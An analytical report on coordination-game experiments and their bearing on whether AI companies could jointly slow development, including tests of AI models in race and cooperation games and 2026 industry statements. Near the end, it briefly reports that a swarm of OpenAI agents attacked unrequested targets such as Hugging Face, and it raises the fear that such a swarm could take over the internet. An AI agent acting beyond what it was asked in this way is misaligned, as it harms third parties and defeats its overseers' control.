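Fatas, Neugebauer and Perote (2004) point out that the original result rests on only seven independent observations, but it has held up in many later experiments. Researchers disagree about how far it generalises. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They cite experiments in which players did better because the best outcome paid more, high effort cost less or the game lasted longer. In one, players had 101 effort levels instead of seven and about twice as many rounds, and when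 they tried a new level, it tended to be a higher one. A standard that developers can raise in small steps over several years may therefore be easier to reach than one they must adopt all at once.

### Expectations about the other players

Even pairs of players can fail to coordinate. In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*, by Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1990), people played a series of games in pairs, with a new partner each time. Each game offered three choices. Two formed a coordination game with a better and a worse equilibrium. The third was a cooperative choice that a self-interested player would never make, because another choice always paid more.

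Cooper and colleagues found that players settled on an equilibrium, but not always the better one. Changing only the payoffs from the cooperative choice could change which equilibrium they reached, even though hardly anyone ended up making that choice. Cooper and colleagues explain this by suggesting that players initially think they might meet a cooperative partner, and take that possibility into account when choosing. A developer's choice between standards might likewise depend on how it would fare against an unusually generous rival, even if it will probably never meet one.

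The same team published a simpler stag hunt in 1992. The risky choice paid 1,000 points if both players made it and nothing if only one did, while the safe choice always paid 800. The risk was therefore worth taking only if a player was at least 80% sure the other would take it too. Without communication, coordination failure was very common. AI companies face the same rivals year after year, so they are more like Van Huyck's fixed pairs than the strangers in this experiment.

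Doubts about how others make decisions can also lower effort when the payoffs stay the same. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) gave each member of a four-person group 20 hours to divide between a private project and a joint one. The private project paid a member 1 per hour. The joint project paid every member 1.6 for each hour put in by the member who contributed least. A player who moves an hour to the joint project gains 0.6 if all the others match it and loses 1 if they do not, so the adoption threshold is 5/8, as in the developers' table.

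Participants who could not use AI themselves contributed an average of 12.6 hours when nobody in the group could use it, and 10.4 when they knew that others might. Atella-Suri and Kube had thought contributions might rise instead, since AI advice could help people see that high effort by everyone was best. About the same share of participants matched their effort to that of others in both cases, but they expected less effort from people who might be consulting AI.

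### A danger threshold that nobody can locate

A party may have little reason to hold back when each bit of restraint lowers a general risk only slightly, but a known point of no return changes this. Climate negotiations usually look like a prisoner's dilemma, because each country gains by letting the others cut their emissions. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that fear of crossing a dangerous threshold can turn these negotiations into a coordination game, in which collective action to avoid the threshold is almost assured. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not change this result, but uncertainty about the location of the threshold made cooperation collapse.

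*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested how much uncertainty about a threshold it takes to make coordination fail. The experimenters divided 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05, but every member lost €15 if the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold. The threshold was 150 chips on average, and the experimenters varied how precisely the students knew it.

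Without a threshold, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, since even a cheap chip returns only half its price to the person who buys it. If the threshold is known to be 150, everyone contributing 15 chips is an equilibrium, because a student who contributes less saves at most €6 and loses €15. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, since one student cannot reach 150 alone.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range w chips wide. Near the top of the range, one more expensive chip costs a student €0.95 after its return and lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w. It is worth buying only if

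15/w ≥ 0.95,

so the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. Anything wider brings back the prisoner's dilemma.

| Threshold in chips | Predicted game | Results for ten groups | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Coordination game | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Coordination game | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
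| 140 to 160 | Prisoner's dilemma | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | Prisoner's dilemma | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | Prisoner's dilemma | One reduced the risk by 7% | 18% |

The pledges in the last column were nonbinding. Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and announced what they would give. Most kept their pledges when doing so was in their own interest as long as the others did too. Otherwise, students used pledges to get other people to contribute.

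Nobody knows how capable AI systems must be to cause a catastrophe. If the plausible range is wide, one developer's restraint removes only a little of the risk, and the developers may face a prisoner's dilemma even though they all fear the same disaster. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing avoid this problem because they know exactly where the safety threshold is.

Better tests for dangerous capabilities could help, but perhaps only if they greatly narrow the range of uncertainty. In the experiments, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 did not help, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 turned certain failure into frequent success.

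The critical width also depends on the size of the loss. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the same formula would give a critical width of about 158 chips, and the game would remain a coordination game even with the widest threshold range in the table. A developer that thinks a catastrophe would destroy everything it values may therefore have a reason to hold back even when it is very uncertain where the threshold lies, while one that counts only its lost profits may not. Unlike the students, AI developers cannot make up for one another's shortfalls if any one of them can cause the disaster alone.

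According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

### A race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, reports the experiment closest to AI development. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a technology company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

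In each round, players got 1 point each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If only one played Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything, a risk the loser didn't face. The chance of this was the share of rounds the winner had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

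Suppose first that each player must choose one action for the whole race. The table shows the expected points.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Adoption threshold for Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | None, since Unsafe always pays more |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 0.03 |

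"Both safe" becomes an equilibrium when the maximum risk reaches about 51.5%. At that point, the payoff for choosing Unsafe against a safe rival falls to 59, which is what each player gets when both are safe. "Both unsafe" remains an equilibrium until the maximum risk reaches about 92.1%, where its payoff falls to 5.4, which is what a lone safe player gets. Between these two levels, both outcomes are equilibria and the players are in a coordination game. A player needs considerable trust in the other to choose Safe at 60%, but almost none at 90%.

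In the real experiment, however, players could change their choice every round, so always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. A rival can win by half a step by playing Unsafe once and Safe from then on. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a rival who does this takes a 10% risk and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. At 10% and 60%, in every equilibrium, players either always play Unsafe or open with Unsafe and then copy. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to open with Safe and then copy. A player who does this against an unsafe rival stays half a step behind and so never faces the risk of losing everything.

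Both versions of the theory predict much safer play at 90% than at 60%. Fernández Domingos and Han registered this hypothesis before collecting data, but from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both treatments. The researchers also registered a prediction that people's attitudes to risk would influence their choices. Participants first chose among six gambles of increasing risk, but the gamble they picked did not predict how they played the race.

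The 10% treatment ran later, after the first results differed from the model's predictions. Unsafe choices rose to 64%. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for participants' backgrounds and how the race unfolded. The treatments also drew different participants, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% treatment and 23% of the 60% treatment.

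The paper's better-known findings are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their registered hypotheses had failed. Their regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants. In a simple regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This could mean that unsafe behaviour spreads from one player to the other, or that some pairs were riskier throughout. When the analysis accounts for each pair's general level of risk-taking, the association is less than half as large as in a comparable regression that does not, and it just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

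The evidence that players who fall behind cut corners to catch up is weaker and mixed. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result is barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those in front somewhat more likely to play Unsafe again.

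After each round, participants could see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk. This is better information than any outside evaluator is likely to provide about AI companies, yet participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. But choosing Unsafe had advantages in this game, and only the player who chose it bore the risk. If a disaster would have harmed both players, they might have been more careful, or each might have relied on the other to be careful.

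### AI models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with seven AI models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but it did not play like a person. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of people's choices, but one of the worst predictors of the model's. People also varied widely at every risk level, while most of the models stayed within a narrow range.

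Claude Opus 5 followed the theory's predictions more closely than people did. It almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its average of 33% implies that it also mostly chose Safe at 60%, where people did not. But it was playing against a copy of itself, and a copy that reasons the same way is much less likely than a rival company to choose Unsafe when the other player chooses Safe.

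Pham and colleagues warn that a model can make a valid move every round without understanding the race. They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly and looked up the payoff for a single round without error. It was right only 37% of the time when reconstructing the current state of the race, 22% when updating that state after a move, and 17% when calculating an expected payoff. The seven models were not given this test and may do better.

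The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. When a prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured attitudes to risk had made almost no difference. The models' results are therefore weak evidence of how human executives would behave, and they apply to AI agents only under particular prompts.

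### From players to companies

The participants in these experiments were mostly students or online workers who made decisions within minutes and for small sums. A company has lawyers who can draft an agreement, a board that can ask for more analysis, and years to watch its rivals. Several of these differences should help companies coordinate. Players did better when they kept the same partners, had more rounds or could move in smaller steps, and AI companies have all three advantages. Companies can also hire people to calculate risks, so they may not repeat the participants' failure to distinguish a 60% risk from a 90% one.

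The main difficulty remains, however, because a board can study its own costs for months and still not know what a rival's board will decide. It also has worse information than Van Huyck's groups, which learned the minimum after every round. A company may not discover for a long time that a competitor has cut its testing. A board that has to explain a lost market to its investors may also want more certainty before it adopts a strict standard alone than a student wants before risking a dollar.

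The failure rates do not carry over to AI companies, because they depend on payoffs that the experimenters chose. Comparisons within an experiment, such as between large groups and pairs or between precise and vague thresholds, are more useful. Van Huyck's large groups also show that a shared interest in the better outcome is not enough to reach it. Their members had nothing to gain by undercutting one another and could see from the payoff table that high effort by everyone was best for all, yet the groups ended at the lowest effort level.

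## Experiments that add a coordinator

Some experimenters have compared players who had help with players who had none. The help ranges from a suggestion that players can ignore to a program that makes their choices for them.

### Public suggestions

In *Credible assignments in coordination games*, Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) added an arbiter who publicly told the players which equilibrium to play but could not reward or punish anyone. Players generally complied when the equilibria paid the same. They were less willing to comply when the arbiter chose an equilibrium that paid everybody less than another one.

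*Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game* applies the idea to a stag hunt. Most players failed to coordinate on the better outcome without an assignment, but most reached it every time when they had one. The assignment didn't change the payoffs, so it must have worked by changing what players expected each other to do.

In the theory of global games, a small gap in common knowledge can eliminate the better equilibrium, but in this stag hunt the assignment worked just as well when it was only "almost common knowledge". Larger groups may need fuller common knowledge. Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher (2009) let players of a lowest-effort game leave advice for the next group, and the advice helped most when the experimenters read it aloud, so every player knew the others had heard it. A coordinator may therefore achieve less by writing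 to each company separately than by making the same announcement to all of them together.

### When people follow a recommendation

*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) tested how far a recommendation can depart from the players' own interests. Its 192 participants, mostly undergraduates, played Chicken, the game of cautious and bold choices that Aumann used to illustrate private recommendations. Two cautious players got 7 each, and two bold ones got nothing. If only one was bold, that player got 9 and the other got 3. Without recommendations, each player should in theory be bold 40% of the time and earn 5.4 on average, and the participants earned 5.39.

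In half of the rounds, a computer picked a pair of choices at random, one for each player, and privately recommended each player's choice to them. Everyone knew the probabilities, which differed between four versions of the experiment.

| What the computer recommended | Payoff if all obey | Can a player gain by disobeying? | Recommendations followed | Expected if players ignored them | Actual average payoff |
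|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious a third of the time, otherwise one bold | 6.33 | No | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Always one bold | 6.00 | No | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Both cautious 80% of the time, otherwise one bold | 6.80 | Yes | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |
| Both bold 20% of the time, otherwise one bold | 4.80 | No | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |

Players would have earned the most by following the third version, but they largely ignored it. A player told to be cautious knew there was an 8/9 chance that the other had been told the same. If the other player obeyed, being cautious was worth about 6.6 on average and being bold was worth 8. In the last version, nobody could gain by disobeying alone, but following the advice led to a worse result than having no advice, and players mostly ignored that too. People followed a recommendation when obeying was in their interest as long as the other player obeyed, and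 when they could expect to earn more with it than without it. Recommending the high standard to both developers meets both conditions in the coordination game but fails the first in the prisoner's dilemma.

Even the recommendations that people followed did little to raise their earnings. Average payoffs did not differ statistically significantly between the four versions, partly because a recommendation helps only if both players obey it. In the first version, both obeyed in 53% of pairs. If developers obeyed at the 73% rate, two of them in the coordination game would be confident enough in each other to adopt the standard, since the threshold is 62.5%. The same rate would be too low for six independent developers that all need one another, because each would have to be 91% sure of every rival.

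Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested why people disobey recommendations. Their participants played a similar game and followed about 80% of recommendations, according to Duffy and Feltovich. When Cason and Sharma replaced one player in each pair with a robot that always obeyed, the human players followed the recommendations, even in a version where another person collected the robot's earnings. So the players had disobeyed because they doubted that the other person would obey, not out of spite or a sense of fairness. A coordinator that can verify compliance addresses this doubt.

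### Laws as signals

A law can also influence people by showing them what others are likely to do. Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler (2005) tested this with another version of Chicken, in which participants saw a message that highlighted one of the two equilibria. The message made that equilibrium more common, even when participants could see that a spinner had picked it at random. When another participant delivered the message, it had more influence if the experimenters had chosen that person on merit than if they had chosen at random. This gives some experimental support to Myerson's argument that a focal arbitrator needs recognised standing.

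In *Expressive Law: Framing or Equilibrium Selection?* (2003), Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter introduced a penalty too small to change the equilibria of the games they studied. The penalty moved people towards the better equilibrium in a coordination game but did not produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

This matches the developers' tables, where a small penalty helps in the coordination game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. A regulator with weak fines might therefore get companies to follow a testing standard they already want to share, but not a capability limit that each would like to evade.

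### Messages between the players

Players can also try to coordinate by talking to each other. In the 1992 stag hunt experiment by Cooper and colleagues, pairs without messages almost never reached the better outcome in the later rounds. The share of pairs that reached it was 53% when one player could announce an intended choice and 91% when both could. A lone sender still has to guess whether the other player believed the message, while two matching messages reassure both players.

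One-way messages work better when the parties disagree about which equilibrium is best. In a 1989 study of such a game, the same team found that pairs coordinated 95% of the time if one player could send a message but only 55% of the time if both could, because each then tended to announce their own favourite. Companies arguing over two equally strict testing protocols might do best to let one of them, or an outsider, announce which one to use. If they agree on the protocol but do not trust one another, they need every company to send a message.

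In the 1992 game, nobody gained by tricking the other player into taking the risk. In the developers' table, a lax developer gains if its rival is strict, so Aumann's doubts about promises apply. The evidence on his argument is mixed. Charness found that messages worked well in Aumann's example, though less well when the sender had chosen an action before writing the message. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton (2001) compared the two kinds of game and found that messages did less to produce the better outcome when senders could gain from being believed. Promises between AI companies probably help somewhat, but less than one would expect from the 91%.

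A coordinator can make such promises more believable without punishing anyone. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, players signed a voluntary oath to tell the truth, then exchanged messages. Coordination rose by nearly 50%, the messages became more truthful, and recipients trusted them more.

Talk can help even when each player would gain by breaking an agreement. Mark Isaac and James Walker (1988) found it very effective in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to give to a shared fund. But most of Barrett and Dannenberg's students broke their pledges when the danger threshold was very uncertain. It can also be hard to get players in such games to follow an outsider's assignment. *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (2005) reports this difficulty in groups of four when the assignment led to the outcome that was best for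 all of them. People do cooperate in dilemmas, but how much they do varies too widely between settings for a coordinator to count on it.

### Bonuses and managers

Most of these experiments put people in a new situation. AI companies already have habits, so it is also useful to know whether a coordinator can raise the standard in a group that has settled on a low one.

Jordi Brandts and David Cooper studied this in *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006). Groups of four "employees" each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours on a joint task. An employee's payoff was

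200 − 5e + Bm,

where e is the employee's own hours, m is the lowest number of hours in the group, and B is a bonus rate. For the first ten rounds B was 6, and most groups sank to low effort. Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14.

An employee who works ten more hours loses 50 if anyone fails to match the increase, and gains 10B − 50 if everyone does. The adoption threshold for each ten-hour increase is therefore 5/B.

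| Bonus rate | Payoff to each if all work 40 hours | Payoff to each if nobody works | Required confidence that all three others will match a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 240 | 200 | 83% |
| 8 | 320 | 200 | 63% |
| 10 | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| 14 | 560 | 200 | 36% |

On this calculation, a bonus of 14 should have worked much better than a bonus of 8. Raising the bonus improved coordination, but large increases had no more effect than small ones. Once a group had reached high effort, cutting the bonus made little difference.

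Both results make sense if the raise worked mainly as a signal. Everyone saw the bonus go up at the same moment, which gave each employee a reason to think the others would try again. Once they had succeeded together, they could rely on that experience for confidence instead of the bonus. A modest, temporary subsidy for safety testing might work in the same way. But the employees could not gain by undercutting one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, where participants can, the temptation to do so would return as soon as the subsidy ended.

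In *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay*, Brandts and Cooper (2007) then gave each group a manager. The managers were participants too, and they earned more when the group's lowest effort rose. They could raise the employees' bonus at their own expense, and some could also send the employees messages. Messages were more effective than bonuses at getting groups out of low effort. The most effective messages asked for a specific high level of effort, pointed out that everybody would benefit, and suggested that the employees were well paid.

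The managers' messages contained no information about any particular employee, but they gave the group a common target, and every member knew that the others had received it too. This is evidence that a coordinator can help even if it can only announce a standard, provided that the parties are in a coordination game and the announcement is specific.

### Growing a group

Roberto Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) describes a way to avoid the collapse in large groups without using money or messages. Weber started with pairs playing the lowest-effort game and slowly added members until the groups had 12. Groups that started with 12 members ended at low effort, as in earlier experiments. Some of the groups that grew slowly still chose high effort at full size, but only when newcomers had seen how the group behaved before they joined.

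Slow growth reduces the number of people each player is unsure about at once. With van Huyck's payoffs, a player in a new group of 12 has to be about 94% sure of each of the 11 strangers, if they decide independently, before raising effort is worth the risk. When an established group of 11 admits one newcomer, the members have already seen one another choose high effort many times, so most of their doubt is about the newcomer. The newcomer has watched the same history and has good reason to choose high effort too.

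A safety standard could grow in this way, starting with two or three companies that trust each other. LaCroix and Mohseni reached a similar conclusion from their model of small groups. But the people waiting to join Weber's groups could not affect the groups' results, whereas an AI company outside an agreement can take customers from its members or cause an accident that hurts them all. The method therefore suits standards that benefit the first few adopters even before others join.

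### Mediators and contracts between AI models

Stronger coordinators take some of the choice away from the players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such arrangements on six AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. Without these arrangements, nearly all of them refused to cooperate in four games where cooperating lowers a player's own score. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

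One arrangement was a mediator, a third party that acts for any player who delegates to it, following a rule everyone knows in advance. In the developers' prisoner's dilemma, the rule could be to adopt the high standard for both developers if both delegate, and to keep a developer at the low standard if only that developer delegates.

If B delegates, A gets 10 by delegating too and at most 5 by staying out, because the mediator then keeps B at the low standard. If B stays out, the mediator chooses the low standard for A, which A would have chosen anyway. A therefore never loses by delegating and gains 5 if B does the same. A also cannot cheat for a payoff of 12, because the mediator makes the choice. A conditional commitment also protects a developer from being strict alone, but the developer can still break its promise once the commitment takes effect.

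Contracts instead leave the choice with the players and change the payoffs. Suppose the two developers sign an enforceable agreement that whoever undercuts a strict rival must pay that rival 6. The undercutter then gets 12 − 6 = 6, less than the 10 it would get by being strict too. The strict developer gets 0 + 6 = 6, more than the 5 it would get by matching a lax rival. The high standard is now the better choice whatever the other developer does, and no outsider has to provide any money.

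Tewolde and colleagues asked the models to propose mediators or contracts themselves. The models voted on the proposals, and then decided whether to use the winner. In other versions they played repeatedly against the same opponent, or changed opponents each round and saw a record of the new opponent's past behaviour. On a scale where 0 means that nobody cooperates and 1 means that everybody does, the average results over the four games were:

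- 0.07 without any mechanism;
- 0.23 with a detailed record of past behaviour, and 0.32 with a simpler one;
- 0.59 with repeated play;
- 0.70 with a mediator;
- 0.80 with contracts.

The ranking depends on the game. The table gives average payoffs in two of the four dilemmas and in a stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues ran for comparison.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma (full cooperation pays 2) | Public goods game with three players (1.5) | Stag hunt (5) |
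|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.02 | 3.67 |
| Simple record of past behaviour | 1.41 | 1.09 | 4.96 |
| Detailed record of past behaviour | 1.36 | 1.05 | 4.89 |
| Repeated play | 1.77 | 1.17 | 4.79 |
| Mediator | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.71 |
| Contracts | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.33 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, binding arrangements did best and information about past behaviour did worst. In the stag hunt, the order was almost reversed. Information alone brought the models close to the maximum, while contracts gave the smallest improvement and did not solve the problem for two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for such models. Similarly, in the human experiments, assignments, messages and weak penalties worked well where people only had to trust one another, but much less reliably where each could gain by cheating.

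Tewolde and colleagues also simulated competition between models, with users gradually switching to whichever models earned the most. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation disappeared without a mechanism, became universal with a mediator or contracts, and became almost universal with repeated play. In the stag hunt, the population reached the best outcome without any mechanism, because models that chose the better outcome earned more as they became common.

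A mediator does not guarantee cooperation. If B is sure to refuse, A gets 5 whether it delegates or not, so both refusing is still an equilibrium. The mediator has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each developer needs some confidence that the other will delegate. The weaker models often did not delegate even when it was in their interest, which is the main reason mediation scored below contracts on average.

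Mediation was also less effective with more players. It secured 83% of the possible gain in the two-player prisoner's dilemma but only 47% in the three-player public goods game, while contracts secured 84% and 88%. Six companies might find it even harder to agree on a mediator, although they could negotiate for far longer than the models did.

### Advice and promises in high-stakes stories

The games in *CoopEval* are abstract. *GT-HarmBench* puts the same kinds of incentives into 1,535 stories about AI risks and asks models what the decision-maker should do. In one story, two AI companies negotiate a joint standard to prevent abuse of their models, and each would gain most by quietly loosening its safeguards while the other enforced its own.

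Each of 15 models advised both sides separately. The combined choices led to the best total outcome in 61% of all stories, 57% of the stag hunts and 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The models were much less cooperative without the stories. When they saw only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, both sides refused to cooperate in 91% of cases on average, which is close to what Tewolde and colleagues found. How a coordinator describes the choice may therefore matter as well as what it offers, at least to AI advisers.

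The benchmark then tests five mechanisms on six models by adding a sentence or two to each story. Without these additions, the models' share of best outcomes was 62%. It rose by 31 percentage points with a "mediator" but by only 3 with a "contract". The labels refer to different things in *CoopEval*, where contracts did best, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The mediator in *GT-HarmBench* is only added text saying that a respected outsider recommends a particular action, always one that leads to a good joint outcome. It does not act for anyone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a purely self-interested player would ignore this advice. The large effect shows that the models are willing to follow a recommendation in their instructions, not that the recommendation changed anyone's incentives. Executives who stand to lose a market have stronger reasons to resist such a recommendation than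 the models do.

The contract in *GT-HarmBench* states that the *other* party has bound itself to cooperate, but leaves the model's own side free to exploit this. In versions of Chicken, where the worst outcome occurs if neither side gives way, telling each side that the other was bound to give way raised the share of mutual disasters from 6% to 38%. A nonbinding message to the same effect raised it to 26%. In these disasters, each side pushed ahead on the assurance that the other would give way.

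One-sided assurances can therefore be dangerous when the parties want to exploit each other's restraint. A coordinator that publicises one company's promise to slow down may encourage a rival to speed up if the rival's payoff for doing so is 12. Conditional commitments avoid this because neither promise takes effect without the other.

### The experimenter's free coordinator

In all of these experiments, the players received a coordinator without having to create or pay for one. They had no reason to suspect that the arbiter favoured a rival or that the robot would stop following instructions. Nobody had to persuade a legislature to fund the bonus, and the computer applied every rule without mistakes or delay.

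*CoopEval* comes closest to testing how parties might create a coordinator, because the models designed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. But the experimenters' software then carried out the winning proposal exactly as written. AI companies would first have to find a body able to do that, give it access to their plans, and trust it to treat their rivals the same way, and none of these experiments tested whether they would.

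## What AI companies, their staff and the public say they prefer

In the experiments, the experimenter set the payoffs, so there was no need to ask players whether they preferred the better outcome. Nobody knows the payoffs in AI development, so the premise that every developer would like everyone to follow a strict standard rests largely on what people say they prefer.

Someone can prefer that everyone slow down without being willing to slow down if the others did. The table shows how a developer in each of the two games would honestly answer, given the payoffs from the running example. The last column gives the answers of a developer that would rather race, perhaps because it thinks the danger is small.

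| Question | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma | Developer that prefers a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you like everyone to adopt the high standard? | Yes (10 against 5) | Yes (10 against 5) | No |
| Would you adopt it if the others did? | Yes (10 against 7) | No (10 against 12) | No |
| Would you adopt it alone? | No (0 against 5) | No (0 against 5) | No |

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game, a developer may want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. The games differ only in whether it would slow down if the others did. A developer in the prisoner's dilemma has a strong reason to lie about this, because its payoff rises from 5 to 12 if a rival believes its promise and slows down. Aumann's argument about cheap talk gives a smaller reason to doubt a developer's answer in the coordination game too.

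### Staff of the AI companies

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,171 signatures. They warn that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time", but that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow all the leading developers together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

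The signatories want the means to slow down later, but do not ask anyone to slow down now. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) goes beyond the text they signed by describing it as an endorsement of a coordinated slowdown. People who agree that they need the means to slow down could still disagree about when to use them.

The signatories also write that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Both games predict this unwillingness. The statement contains no promise that any company would stick to a joint slowdown once its rivals had begun one.

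Many of the signatories are senior, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. So some of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown want to be able to do it. The number of signatures is weaker evidence of what staff as a whole want, because employees who did not sign may have found the text too strong or too weak, or may have worried about their careers.

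John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a game-theoretic reason for signing. He wrote that the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination mechanisms may be needed, and that he would like companies to start designing them before the government gets involved. A public list of names suits this purpose because a researcher at Google can see who signed at OpenAI, and knows that the people at OpenAI can see the Google names too. But the list establishes common knowledge only that many people want the option of slowing down together, which is the top row of the table.

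Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, went further than signing. Early in September he quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Romoser and colleagues report that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, and others in Silicon Valley said Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups hostile to the industry, and that Coxon said he had acted alone. Giving up a job is a bigger sacrifice than signing a list, so his resignation is better evidence that he believes what he says, but it doesn't show what his former employers would do if their rivals slowed down.

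### The statements of 12 September 2026

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they favoured a slower pace of AI development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that both doubted an international agreement was feasible.

On 12 September, Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to pace itself. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors. The other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm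 with similar faults could take over the internet.

His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access and lets them report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs government support, partly for legal reasons.
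- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic promised to do only one thing alone, which was to let evaluators in, and evaluators do not slow a company down by themselves. Amodei also limited how far companies in democracies should slow down together. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he wrote that they can give up no more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He hopes that slowing down would give safety work an extra year or two. If the lead is shorter than that, an agreement among democracies cannot provide that time without China. Anthropic likewise writes in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies "must lead" in AI. The company prefers a slowdown that preserves the current ranking, which a rival in second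 place may not want.

Three rivals responded within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m. Eastern time, an hour after the essay appeared. Musk had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause, but this time he made no specific commitment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that "the details need working through".

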